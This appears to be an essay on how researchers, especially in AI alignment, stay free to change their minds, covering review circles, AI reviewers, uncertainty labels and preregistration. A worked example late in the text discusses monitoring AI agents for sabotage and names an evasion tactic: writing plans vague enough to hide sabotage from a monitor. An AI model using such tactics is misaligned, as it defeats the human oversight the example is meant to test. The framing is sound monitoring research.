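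Even after getting into a network, Dai worried about not being invited again after making a poor comment or failing to make a good one. That would mean missing important arguments, since many drafts become public much later or never. Dai had got access to a couple of important drafts only by finding out about them by accident and asking. Some of the other readers never took part in public forums, so Dai also felt pressure to make a good first impression on them.

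Raemon said this had significantly changed their view, and now suspected that privacy reassured authors more than commenters. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had felt the same anxiety, though not strongly or often. Evan R. Murphy suggested that Google Docs could let commenters hide their names from each other, or show their comments only to the author.

Readers who worry about being invited again may hold back the most helpful questions. Asking an author to work through a simple example, for instance, can look like a failure to understand the draft. A forum user who was outside Harms's circle, and so didn't risk losing a place in it, made one such request. It led Harms to the flaw in *CAST*, which the invited early readers had apparently missed.

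A review circle can also share its author's blind spots. Authors tend to invite people who already find their subject interesting and their approach reasonable, so an assumption that seems obvious to the author may seem obvious to the reviewers too. Authors also usually know what their reviewers think, whereas Tetlock and colleagues found the most complex thinking in people who didn't know their audience's views. Inviting at least one reader whose reaction is hard to predict might help with both problems, though nobody seems to have tested this on research drafts.

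### Butterfly ideas

Even a friendly expert can criticise an idea too soon. LessWrong writer Elizabeth van Nostrand calls thoughts that are too fragile for a serious argument "butterfly ideas". In her comparison, someone shows a friend a butterfly to demonstrate flight, and the friend crushes it and holds up the broken wings as proof that butterflies can't fly.

An early idea may depend on an intuition its author can't yet put into words, and the first explanation may be much worse than the idea. A critic who refutes that explanation can easily leave both critic and author thinking the idea isn't worth pursuing. Van Nostrand believes very few ideas start out ready for this kind of argument, so without a period sheltered from criticism, people will abandon good ones before they become useful.

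When she wants to protect an early idea from criticism, she starts by saying "this is a butterfly idea", which tells friends that she wants encouragement for now. It also makes encouragement less risky for them, because helping her explore an idea doesn't mean they agree with it, and agreeing with it doesn't commit them to act on it. If she forgets to say this and a friend starts attacking the idea, she can still ask them to stop.

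Vague criticisms can also need protection from demands for justification. At a start-up where van Nostrand worked, people could say "FUD", short for fear, uncertainty and doubt, when they wanted to discuss a vague worry without justifying it. As a result, colleagues raised problems earlier, including some that would have made a project fail. Reviewers could use a similar word when they feel that something is wrong in part two but can't identify it. Soares had this difficulty with natural abstractions.

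Van Nostrand seldom discusses butterfly ideas in public or in large group chats. People there often half-read what she wrote and answer a simplified version, which ruins an idea that depends on nuance and context. She once discussed an early version of an essay in public and got a lot of unproductive yelling that made it harder to think. Later, when the idea was ready, an argument with John Wentworth improved it. She therefore publishes mostly what she can defend, and regrets this a little because public discussion is a good way to meet people interested in the same early ideas. When readers proposed an online group for protecting such ideas, she thought it was worth trying but doubted it would work as well as a conversation with a close friend.

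Sheltering an idea from criticism can itself make people attached to it. If friends encourage an author for three months and nobody is allowed to attack the idea, the author becomes more confident and does more work on something untested. Encouragement would hardly have helped the planner in Tomasik's essay, who pushed a flawed plan through after months of work. One LessWrong reader admits that they sometimes describe an idea as one they feel "precious about" instead of calling it a butterfly, which suggests that fragility and attachment can be hard to tell apart.

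In van Nostrand's best example, an idea was protected from criticism only briefly. A close friend had an idea that would have demanded a lot from van Nostrand, and she started arguing against it. The friend told her to stop ruining their dreams, so she asked about their goals and how they read the evidence instead. Within about a week, all her objections had turned out to be right, and they agreed not to go ahead. She still valued the conversation because she learned what her friend wanted, but she said it had taken a lot of effort and was worth it only for someone so close.

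So a sheltered period can end with the author giving up the idea, at least if it lasts only a week and the friend keeps the objections in mind. But this was one conversation between friends, and van Nostrand presumably chose it because it turned out well. An author who asks for shelter could reduce the danger by setting a date for criticism to begin.

### An editor for people without a network

All of this works only if the author knows suitable people. In the discussion of Dai's question, somebody suggested a "draft party", a page where LessWrong users could share unfinished work. Elo had proposed similar things and had tried line-editing other people's posts, but got a poor reception. Raemon thought the ideas were good but that the edits had surprised people who hadn't thought of their posts as drafts.

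LessWrong pays a professional editor to give users free feedback on their drafts. The editor, Justis, explains in *PSA* (2025) that a button at the bottom of the site's post editor opens a chat with him, and that he aims to give feedback within about a day. He will correct typos, check whether an argument makes sense, or say whether a post suits the site. Users can send him a whole sequence, one draft at a time or all together. In four years, LessWrong had asked only one person to slow down.

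A user needs at least 100 karma to see the button, so newcomers must earn upvotes before they can get this private help. Users must also normally intend to post the finished piece on LessWrong. Justis describes himself as numerate enough to engage usefully with most technical submissions, though refereeing a new theorem would take more expertise. The users who thanked him mostly mentioned clarity, and two had learned from him to say what they meant by words like "this" and "that".

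Clearer prose indirectly helps readers find errors, because they can't check a claim they can't identify. The service can also change an author's thinking. Some comments on one user's draft made the user realise, one after another, what needed to change, but something more urgent came up and the draft is still unpublished. If the original argument was wrong, the author has no public position to defend.

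### What AI reviewers catch

Anyone can also ask an AI model to criticise a draft, which requires neither karma nor friends willing to read it. Justis runs his own blog posts past several models, but finds them pretty bad at catching subtler inconsistencies and says their rewording often changes the meaning. He acknowledges that, as a human editor, he would be expected to say this, and recommends trying both AI and human feedback.

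RoastMyPost is a free experimental tool that runs several AI checks on a blog post and shows the results beside the text. The checks cover factual claims, fallacies, links, forecasts, spelling and arithmetic. The developers warn that the tool raises many false alarms, and early users agreed. One reported that it had marked the main thesis of a post as false, citing as evidence the arguments the post was trying to refute. Another clicked through many of its warnings and found almost none that called for an edit. Someone who writes about philosophy still found it somewhat useful for showing how readers might misunderstand a draft.

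RoastMyPost's mathematics check mostly handles simple arithmetic. It would not have caught the mistake in Harms's formula, because every step of the calculation was correct and the mistake was in what the formula rewarded. But RoastMyPost launched with a 2025 model and narrow checks that used little compute, so its performance is weak evidence of what a current model can do when an author asks it to spend an hour attacking one argument.

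There is better evidence from academic publishing. A 2026 Alignment Journal survey of automated tools for peer review describes a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. The conference gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review one clearly labelled AI review, with no score and no recommendation to accept or reject. Each review took less than a day and cost under a dollar.

The organisers got 5,834 responses to a survey about the results. Respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures of quality, with the largest advantages in finding technical errors, raising points nobody had considered, and suggesting improvements to the presentation.

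| What reviewers said about the AI review | Share |
|---|---|
| It caught concerns that humans would struggle to catch | 46.6% |
| It missed things that humans would catch | 49.4% |
| It changed their evaluation of the paper | 13.8% |

The AI reviews were weakest at judging whether a paper was new or important. They were also wordy, made petty criticisms and sometimes misread the paper. These figures measure opinions, and nobody planted errors in the papers to see how many the AI would find. The people who answered the survey may also have felt more strongly about AI than those who didn't. Still, thousands of respondents gave the AI higher marks for spotting technical errors, which is what Harms and Wentworth most needed from their readers.

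Smaller studies suggest the same. The medical journal *NEJM AI* asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to review clinical trials that several editors already thought they would probably accept. The models found problems that some human reviewers had missed, such as implausible justifications for the number of patients. The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, compared human and AI ratings of a few dozen papers. The strongest models agreed with humans about as well as humans agreed with each other, though the sample was too small for a precise estimate. Two reviewers who give a paper the same rating can also both miss its central mistake.

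AI can improve human criticism too. At the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, a model checked more than 20,000 randomly selected reviews for vague comments, rudeness and complaints already addressed in the paper. It sent the reviewers private suggestions before the authors saw the reviews. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27% revised their reviews, and judges who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one 89% of the time. A member of a review circle who is afraid of making a stupid comment could use a model the same way.

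In 2025, Allen-Zhu and Xu proposed that authors and reviewers each try to convince an AI arbitrator instead of one another. They reason that an argument is easier to judge once both sides have made their case. This might help with a stubborn author, because the author would no longer be the only judge of whether an objection had succeeded. The main test so far used a single paper that ICLR had rejected.

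Newer models are considerably better at mathematics than those in these trials, so the results probably understate how many technical errors an author can now catch before posting. The gain is likely to be smaller for claims that a research agenda is promising, because these depend on the kind of judgement that was weakest in the AAAI reviews. Authors are also most likely to commit to these claims too early.

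### Paying for expert attention

In *An Alignment Journal*, the founders of the new journal say they think careful review is scarce because reviewers get too little for it. They call peer review a public good, since the whole field benefits from learning which ideas deserve attention, but the person who spends two days finding out gets almost nothing. Forums don't solve this, because expert comments there earn no academic credit and which posts people read depends on trends. Machine learning conferences organise reviews, but the founders describe their reviewers as rushed and weakly motivated. Traditional journals often lack people who know the alignment literature.

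Their remedy is to pay for speed and care. One starting point in *An Alignment Journal* offers $100 plus $20 a page, doubled if the review is excellent. Reviewers would get another $100 for each week they beat a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing a public summary. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper that arrived a week early would earn $600:

100 + (20 × 20) + 100 = 600

An excellent one that arrived two weeks early and led to the summary would earn $1,500:

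2 × (100 + 20 × 20) + (2 × 100) + 300 = 1,500

The founders expect to spend about $3,000 a paper on reviewers. They estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, so paying reviewers would add 1.5% to 6% to that cost.

The journal's founders had already tried a simpler scheme for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference, offering $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. The first reports came promptly, but reviewers were slow to reply to authors after the conference. The founders couldn't separate the effect of the money from that of the conference deadline. The slow replies matter because an author often needs a second exchange to see why an objection is right. Some experts can't take the money, including most who work for government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, though the journal plans to let them direct it to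 a charity.

The journal tries to avoid some of the losses Dai described. Its review discussions are confidential, but for each accepted paper, one reviewer turns the discussion into a public summary covering the paper's strengths, weaknesses and caveats, and who should read it. The authors don't have to agree with the summary, and they can withdraw the paper if they can't accept it. The journal also lists papers under review on its website so anyone can volunteer to review them. Editors still judge the volunteers' expertise, but an outsider no longer needs to know the author to volunteer.

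*The Alignment Journal* doesn't give authors a private stage, however, because it requires each manuscript to be on a public preprint site, under the authors' names, before submission. By the time a reviewer finds a mistake, the authors have taken a public position. An author who wants expert criticism before going public still needs a review circle. The journal also asks for arguments "precise enough to be wrong", which rules out most butterfly ideas.

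It may make reversals easier in another way, because the editors say they would like more negative results, including counterexamples, refutations of published work, and attempts at formalisation whose failure can be explained. A researcher whose formula turns out to reward the wrong thing could publish that finding, provided the explanation teaches readers something general.

The journal opened submissions to everyone on 22 October 2026, according to *The Alignment Journal*. Later that month, its homepage listed four papers under review, which together needed nine reviewers and had three. Two of the papers had none. This was only days after the opening, too early to judge well how fast the places will fill, but the journal still had to find willing reviewers even though it offered payment.

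## Do labels of uncertainty keep an author free to change course?

An author with no review circle can post an idea publicly and label it unfinished. This takes seconds, but it is less clear what the label changes for the author or anyone else.

### The labels in use

The best-known label is the epistemic status, a note at the top of a post saying how confident the author is and why. The custom seems to have started with a blogger called muflax, who wanted to keep old texts after a change of mind without readers thinking muflax still endorsed them. *Epistemic State* (muflax, 2011) explains that a marker on each page showed whether muflax still believed it, and is itself marked "believed".

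When Raemon (2018), in *[Feature Idea] Epistemic Status*, proposed making epistemic statuses an official feature of LessWrong, users discussed how the custom had changed. One of them, quanticle, recounted that the essayist Gwern Branwen had borrowed muflax's markers and added a fixed list of probability words from intelligence reports. The blogger Scott Alexander then turned the markers into free text, mostly to flag wild speculation, and other writers began using them for jokes. By then quanticle ignored most epistemic statuses.

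Other labels apply to a whole post or series. Posting something as a quick take signals to readers not to expect much polish, and some authors start a title with "Half-Baked Idea" so that readers won't reject it at once. The introduction to *Alignment Stream of Thought*, a LessWrong sequence, states "low-to-middling confidence in any conclusions drawn". Its author had been spending too long editing and wanted to post isolated ideas before fully working them out.

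The EA Forum sets aside weeks for publishing drafts. *Announcing Draft Amnesty Week (October 13-19)* invited people to publish unfinished, below-standard or uncertain work during the second such week of 2025, and the forum held another in February 2026. Authors tag their drafts and can paste in a notice that the drafts may not be fully thought through or fact-checked.

### Early results from the laboratories

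AI companies have adopted similar notices. Anthropic's interpretability team publishes a series of short reports. In the June edition, *Circuits Updates* (2026), the team asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's preliminary experiments at a lab meeting, not like a mature paper. It made the same request the previous September in *Circuits Updates* (2025). Another Anthropic team started the *Alignment Science Blog* on the same model, for early findings that it doesn't think warrant a full publication.

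OpenAI's *Hello World* introduces the company's alignment blog as a "lab notebook" for ideas that are too early, too narrow or too fast-moving for a paper. OpenAI wants to share promising ideas early and get feedback, but it also promises that the posts will be "rigorous research contributions". Readers who find a mistake may wonder whether to judge the post as a notebook entry or as rigorous research.

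Google DeepMind's researchers mostly post informal work directly to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* is one of a series of "informal research updates" from the company's interpretability team. The team took two Gemini models that had only had their initial training on large amounts of text and applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on examples of good answers. It then compared them with the finished models. Their results on safety tests were remarkably similar, so later stages of training seemed to contribute little. The team warned that this might not hold for other model families or later versions of Gemini. These warnings are more useful than the word "informal" because they identify where the finding might fail.

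### Does a label make it cheaper to back down?

A label might make it easier to change course, because an author who never claimed to be sure has less to take back. It leaves the author the social line of retreat that Salamon and Rayhawk suggested. Raemon had such a case in mind, a post by Sarah Constantin that sounded much more confident than she was. When some readers complained, she replied that she found it harder to think while checking whether her words were modest enough. If authors state their confidence separately, they can make a claim concrete enough to be wrong without pretending to be certain.

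The evidence on this question is testimony, and most of it is about posting ideas rather than giving them up. In *Epistemic statuses are lazy, and that is a good thing*, a blogger admits to first using such labels as a "hack" for publishing half-baked ideas that would otherwise have felt too uncomfortable to share. Nobody seems to have compared how often authors retract labelled and unlabelled claims. The comparison would be hard to interpret because authors tend to label ideas they already doubt, and they would probably drop those more readily with or without a label. If labels make it easier to publish but no easier to retract, authors will end up with more public positions.

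Some researchers admit a reversal without a label of uncertainty to soften it. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, for example, Shah and Farquhar (2026) plainly restated Google DeepMind's move away from sparse autoencoders.

muflax's markers dealt more directly with lock-in of public statement, because changing one word was enough to withdraw support from an old page. An epistemic status written on the day of publication does this only if the author comes back to update it. Neither kind of label necessarily loosens the author's private belief, any more than throwaway sheets did for Deutsch and Gerard's students.

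### Does a label change how people criticise?

*Epistemic status*, an explainer on the EA Forum, suggests that a note such as "just figuring things out, really uncertain" might make commenters feel more welcome to point out flaws, and make them more generous when they do. This is plausible, but the explainer doesn't compare comments on posts with and without a note.

The EA Forum's *Draft Amnesty (2026)* offers authors a notice with three options for the response they want. They can ask for comments that develop the idea and say that criticism of the argument won't be as useful yet, welcome the usual constructive feedback, or tell readers to "fire away". An author who discourages criticism gets some of the protection van Nostrand wants for butterfly ideas, but gives up the main benefit of posting early. Readers can also hide Draft Amnesty posts from the front page, so some potential critics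 may never see them.

*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental evidence about hedges within the text, though from academic papers. The researchers asked 12 AI models to revise 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT so that the text would hold up under peer review. They counted "ungrounded qualifications", which restrict or question a claim without support in the material the model had. In paragraphs analysing results, the human authors wrote 0.04 of these per 100 words, GPT-6-astra wrote 1.30 and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 0.08. Across all the paragraphs, GPT-6-astra also weakened or narrowed 38% of the authors' claims and retracted 7.9%.

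AI reviewers gave higher scores to rewrites that addressed a reviewer's likely concerns, and the scores fell when Liao and colleagues removed only the qualifications. In a small study, human readers found the same rewrites harder to read. An author who uses an AI reviewer to prepare a post may therefore get a higher score for caution that makes the post harder for people to read.

Two PhD students checked GPT-6-astra's rewrites against the full papers and found that its retractions mostly corrected overstatements, but most of the qualifications it added were redundant. The models added almost no qualifications when asked only to polish the text. An author can ask a model to check each claim, then keep only the corrections that the evidence supports.

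### Does a label stop people from trusting too much?

Psychologists have tested this more thoroughly for statistics. In the first experiment in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text gave an official estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work. Some participants saw only the number. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or were told that there was some uncertainty and that the number could be "somewhat higher or lower".

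| What people saw | Perceived uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number and verbal warning | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

People noticed the range, but it didn't significantly reduce their trust, while the verbal warning reduced it a good deal. The unemployment range was narrow, though, extending only about 5% either side of the estimate. Across four online experiments with 4,249 people, verbal warnings lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and ranges lowered it by 0.15. Ranges had almost no effect on trust in the source, which should reassure authors who worry that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent.

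People were worse at noticing how much uncertainty there was. In another experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range and changed "somewhat" to "slightly" or "a lot". Neither change significantly affected how uncertain the number seemed. Adding only the word "estimated" or "around" didn't make the number seem more uncertain. The researchers also questioned 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment on the live BBC News website. Those who saw the rate as 3.9% with the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" thought it slightly more uncertain than those who saw only 3.9%, but trusted it about as much.

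Unlike readers of an official statistic, readers of a forum post often know the author's reputation, and they may read thousands of persuasive words after a one-line warning. *Epistemic status* cautions that people often accept a respected author's conclusions even when a note calls them rough thoughts, and that the note can make the author wrongly confident that readers have been warned. It recommends repeating the uncertainty in the body of the post. The experiments also suggest that vague warnings can lower trust by the wrong amount, since people reacted more strongly to a vague sentence than to a range describing the same uncertainty.

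### When somebody repeats the claim

Even a reader who takes the label seriously may leave it out when passing the idea on. Horn (2001), in *The Consequences of Citing Hedged Statements in Scientific Research Articles*, reported that scientists often change hedges when they paraphrase earlier conclusions, which can change how uncertain those conclusions appear.

*The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (2025) used software to compare citing sentences with the papers they cited. Authors represented a paper more faithfully when it was recent, easy to access and close to their own subject. When a claim had also passed through an intermediary paper, its accuracy tended to track that paper's, so distortions can spread from one citation to the next. Forum posts are free to read, and many of the people citing them work on the same problems, so they may be cited more faithfully than the average paper,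 but nobody seems to have measured this.

In a more extreme case, claims can spread without any support. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traced two popular claims, one about food and one about water, back through chains of citations. About 40% of the chains for the food claim and 30% for the water claim ended in documents that didn't contain the claim. Equal shares ended in documents that made the claim without data or a source.

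Counting words such as "may" and "possibly" doesn't reliably show whether a citation has preserved the source's uncertainty. *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (2021) reports only a moderate correlation, 0.55, between the number of hedges in a sentence and how certain it seemed. For example, a sentence saying that further research must establish whether a relationship is causal clearly expresses uncertainty without using a standard hedge.

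An epistemic status is easy to lose because it is separate from the claims it qualifies. Someone can accurately quote a sentence from the middle of a post without including the warning. A link may show only the title. Google DeepMind's update says that "most" safety-relevant properties "seem" to come from initial training and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) together, but its title says that SFT drives them. Anyone who shares only the title leaves out the hedges.

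### A disclaimer that fits any outcome

The main problem with many labels of uncertainty is that they fit any outcome. An author who marks an idea "exploratory" can claim credit for having it first if it succeeds, and can say they never called it right if it fails. Because neither result conflicts with the label, the author has no clear point at which to give up the idea, and can hold on to it for years while sounding modest.

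Readers also can't use a label to decide which posts to doubt if the author puts it on every post. Suppose an author writes 20 posts, 6 of which contain a serious error. If all 20 are labelled "rough thoughts", a labelled post has a 30% chance of containing a serious error, the same as any post by that author. If the author labels only 8 posts, including 5 of the 6 bad ones, the chance is about 63% for a labelled post and 8% for an unlabelled one. Academic hedging has a similar weakness. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that hedges were nearly universal in most fields, so a hedge does little to distinguish a weak finding from a strong one.

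Anthropic's lab-meeting notice distinguishes the updates from the company's full papers, but not from one another. The details in an update can show readers what a method does worse, which they couldn't learn from the notice. For example, the June edition included a sparse autoencoder that describes a whole message at once instead of each small piece of text. An AI judge preferred its descriptions for coverage 77% of the time. But when the judge had to pick out the right message from ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the new features and 95% with the old ones.

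Critics also need to know where to look. Harms correctly warned that the formula in *CAST* almost certainly failed to capture corrigibility, but the warning gave readers no reason to examine the minus sign.

Raemon's proposal would have replaced free text with a choice between "exploratory", "my best guess" and "authoritative", plus optional comments. Vladimir Nesov objected that fixed categories lose nuance. quanticle answered that this hurts the writer but helps readers, who could compare and filter posts. Raemon was also considering a separate feature that would let authors attach probabilities to individual claims and let readers add their own. This comes closer to solving the problem, because an author may be nearly sure of one claim in a post and guessing at another.

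### Rewriting a vague claim

Suppose an author posts this claim: "Epistemic status: exploratory. Making AI agents write a plan before they act should make sabotage much easier to catch." A critic can't tell whether the author means today's agents or future ones, or whether the agents would be trying to fool a monitor. A more useful version would list the parts of the claim and give each a probability, assuming the parts above it are true.

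| Part of the claim | Author's confidence |
|---|---|
| Agents that write a plan will follow it in at least 95% of ordinary coding tasks. | 80% |
| A monitor that sees plans and actions will catch at least 20 more of 200 planted sabotage attempts than one that sees only actions, with no more false alarms. | 60% |
| The advantage will last after developers train the agents in a way that rewards them for evading the monitor. | 25% |

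The original post sounded like a recommendation, but its author gives the idea about a 12% chance of working against agents that have learned to evade it. That is the chance that all three parts are true (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.25).

The author then states the strongest known objection. An agent could write a plan so general, such as "tidy up the configuration files", that the monitor would find no mismatch between the plan and an act of sabotage. The author promises to drop the idea if access to the plans helps the monitor catch fewer than 20 extra attempts in the test.

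A critic can now run the test, or try writing plans vague enough to hide sabotage. If the advantage disappears once agents learn to evade the monitor, the author can say so without much embarrassment, because they gave that part only a 25% chance. They can still defend the narrower claim about ordinary agents. Anyone who cites one part can cite its probability too.

The probabilities alone wouldn't commit the author to much, because a 60% forecast is compatible with both success and failure. They can be checked over many claims, since about eight in ten of the claims an author rates at 80% should turn out to be true. For a single idea, the promise to drop it commits the author more, though the author could still break the promise by blaming a badly built monitor.

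Writing all this also takes time, and an author with a very early idea may not know enough to do it. Inventing precise numbers would make the idea look more developed than it is. The author could still write "I don't yet know what would change my mind", which is more informative than the label "exploratory" and shows readers where they could help.

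## Can an author commit to a method instead of a conclusion?

An author who promises to drop an idea if it fails a particular test tells readers how to settle the question without claiming to know the answer. If people cling to whatever they publicly commit to, authors may do better to commit to a procedure. Experimental scientists have used a formal version of this for years, so there is some evidence about how it works and how it goes wrong.

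### Fixing the plan before the results

Preregistration means recording the question, method and analysis plan before seeing the results. Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether a short lesson improves children's memory. Before collecting data, she writes down her hypothesis, how many children she will test, her rules for excluding results and which statistical test she will run. She stores the plan in a public archive that dates it and prevents her from editing it. Then she follows the plan and labels any further analysis as exploratory.

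This removes choices that she could otherwise make after seeing which ones helped. If the lesson does nothing, a single test still has a 5% chance of a false positive at the usual threshold. If she tries five independent analyses and reports the best, the chance rises to 23%:

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

Analyses of the same data overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 5%. This can happen even if she is honest, as long as the analysis that worked seems a little more sensible to her than the others.

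For a registered report, the researcher submits a study plan to a journal and answers the reviewers before carrying out the study, as *Pre-registration and Registered Reports* explains. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, reviewers first judge whether the question matters and whether the plan can answer it. If so, the journal promises to publish the final paper whatever the results, provided the authors use the agreed methods. The authors can make only minor changes, with the editor's approval, but may add exploratory analyses at the end. *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it.

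At acceptance, the psychologist has publicly claimed only that her question is worth asking and that her experiment is a fair way to answer it. A disappointing result contradicts neither claim and can't stop publication. She also gets expert criticism while she can still fix a design mistake by rewriting a paragraph. Committing to a method in this way should help most with keeping her from being locked into a public statement. It does less about private belief, since she may be just as fond of her lesson as before.

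### More negative results

Registered reports contain negative results much more often than ordinary papers. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared results for the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. They were positive in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Psychologists' hunches are surely not right 96% of the time, so many negative results must be missing from ordinary journals, or some must have been reported as positive. Researchers may also save registered reports for hypotheses they doubt, such as other people's findings that they want to replicate, which would explain part of the difference.

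Parapsychology, the study of supposed abilities such as telepathy, tried an early version of the format. According to *Registered reports*, 28.4% of statistical tests in ordinary papers were significant (66 of 232), compared with 8.4% in papers registered in advance (11 of 131). A sceptic about telepathy would expect about 5% of tests to be significant by chance, and 8.4% is close enough to 5% for chance to explain the gap between them.

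Preregistration seems to help less when no journal has promised to publish the study whatever the results. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) found positive results in 64% of preregistered psychology publications, including some registered reports, and in 79% of those that weren't preregistered.

In *Initial evidence of research quality of registered reports* (2021), Soderberg, Errington and colleagues had 353 researchers review registered reports and ordinary papers on similar topics. The study covered 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers, rated on 19 criteria (*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*). The reviewers rated the registered reports much higher for the rigour of their methods and analysis, and about the same for novelty and creativity. Ordinary papers scored higher on none of the criteria. These ratings answer a common worry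 that fixing a plan in advance makes research dull. But the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that registered reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) describes the study as observational, so careful researchers may have been more likely to choose the format.

All of these studies measured papers, not what their authors believed afterwards. Someone who publishes a negative result can still think that a better experiment would have worked. There is good evidence that committing to a procedure changes what researchers report, but we can only guess whether it changes their minds.

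### Do authors follow their own plans?

A commitment to a method means little if the author quietly abandons it. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) checked the first articles in the journal *Psychological Science* to earn a preregistration badge, all published between 2015 and 2017. They had to set aside 11 of the 38 plans, four because they couldn't tell which document was the final plan and seven because the plan left out basic details.

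Of the 27 studies that remained, two followed their plans completely and one disclosed every departure. The other 24 had at least one departure that the authors hadn't fully disclosed. Most of the trouble was in three parts of the plan:

| Part of the plan | Studies that disclosed every departure | Studies with an undisclosed departure |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 6 | 5 |
| Rules for excluding data | 5 | 12 |
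| Statistical analysis | 5 | 13 |

Many of the departures were small, and some probably improved the research. One team planned to test 80 children, recruited an extra one by mistake and said so. A researcher who discovers that the planned analysis doesn't suit the data should change it and tell readers. But readers who see a badge and no mention of changes will assume there weren't any. Claesen and colleagues decided unclear cases in the researchers' favor, so they may have missed some departures. The studies were also early attempts at preregistration, and nobody had reviewed the plans. But *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals*, a newer check using the same approach, found only four manuscripts, 28% of its sample, that either kept to the plan or disclosed every departure.

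*High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2023) reported that new psychological findings could replicate at a high rate. Bak-Coleman and Devezer wrote a critique, and the journal retracted the paper after investigating for more than seven months (Jessica, 2024, *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*). The editors' concerns included that nobody had preregistered the measures and analyses behind the paper's main claim, although the paper stated otherwise, and that the researchers had selected measures and analyses "with knowledge of the data" (retraction notice, quoted in *An own-goal in replication science*, 2024).

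When authors stake their reputations on a procedure, they have less reason to exaggerate their results and more reason to exaggerate how faithfully they followed it. This is probably an improvement, because outsiders can check a paper against a dated public plan but not against what an author privately intended.

### Judging people by how they decide

Registered reports change what a journal rewards. Process accountability applies the same idea to people, by judging them on how they reached a decision instead of how it turned out. In theory, this makes it easier to abandon a failing project, because a manager who decided sensibly can admit the project failed without admitting a mistake.

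In 1992, Simonson and Staw compared ways to stop people putting more money into losing ventures. They reported that people who expected to account for how they made their decision committed less to a failing course, while those who expected to answer for the outcome tended to commit more. This finding was long the main reason to think that holding people accountable for their process would reduce lock-in.

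The accountability finding hasn't replicated well. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists one replication, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021), and records it as failed. They first copied the original materials and procedure as closely as they could, then ran a second experiment with more people and a stronger form of accountability. Neither kind of accountability had any effect in either experiment. The evidence is somewhat better for the underlying tendency to put more money into one's own failing choices. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw's 1976 experiment on personal responsibility.

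A much larger experiment tested accountability from August 2014 to June 2015. In a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, 1,850 people forecast world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by June. They all received the same training, which included looking up how often similar events had happened before. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to be judged on accuracy, on the quality of their forecasting process, or on both equally.

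Half of the process score came from habits that had been associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often. The other half came from other forecasters' ratings of how useful each person's written reasoning was. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. Someone who gives a 75% chance to an event that then happens scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125.

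| What the forecasters were judged on | Brier score of the group's average forecast |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 |
| Accuracy and process | 0.30 |
| Process | 0.33 |

The people judged only on process did worst, and fell further behind as the tournament went on. The gap between individuals was smaller than the gap between group averages, and on one of the two measures of accuracy it wasn't significant overall. A separate group with no accountability scored 0.41, but the researchers hadn't assigned people to it at random from the same pool.

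The process group did write more persuasive explanations. Readers changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time after reading one, compared with 8.2% for explanations from the accuracy group. Most changes were improvements, whichever group wrote the explanation, but the process group's explanations didn't lead to larger improvements. A forum that rewards careful-looking reasoning might likewise get posts that persuade more readers but are no more likely to be right.

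de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, also dispute that process accountability is always better, although it consistently improved judgement in some of their tasks. So the results conflict, partly because the experiments measured different things. Sinking money into a failing venture is close to lock-in of research effort. Forecasting accuracy depends on much else besides willingness to change one's mind.

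The forecasters also had an advantage that alignment researchers lack. About three of their questions were resolved each month, so people judged on accuracy could learn what worked. A researcher with a theory of how minds form concepts may wait five years to find out whether it was any good, and in the meantime the closest substitute for a result is often karma or another grant. Such researchers can't really be judged on outcomes alone. Forecasters judged on both method and accuracy did nearly as well as those judged only on accuracy, which is a reason to pair any commitment to a method with whatever hard results are available along the way.

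### Predictions about a mouse in a maze

In early 2023, Alex Turner's team finished the first phase of a study of a small network that steered a virtual mouse through mazes. During training, the cheese in each maze was always somewhere in the top-right corner region. The team wanted to know whether the mouse would look for cheese placed elsewhere, head for the corner anyway, or do something in between. Before publishing the results, Turner posted *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* under the name TurnTrout and asked readers to post their own forecasts.

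The team members had been recording predictions individually throughout the project, so that they couldn't later convince themselves they had known the answers all along. Turner also promised to share the results whether or not they were impressive or confirmed his first hunches. This was looser than preregistration, because the team already had the results and hadn't yet published its own predictions. But Turner publicly committed to reporting a test of shard theory, his favoured account of how values form, while readers still didn't know whether the theory had done well.

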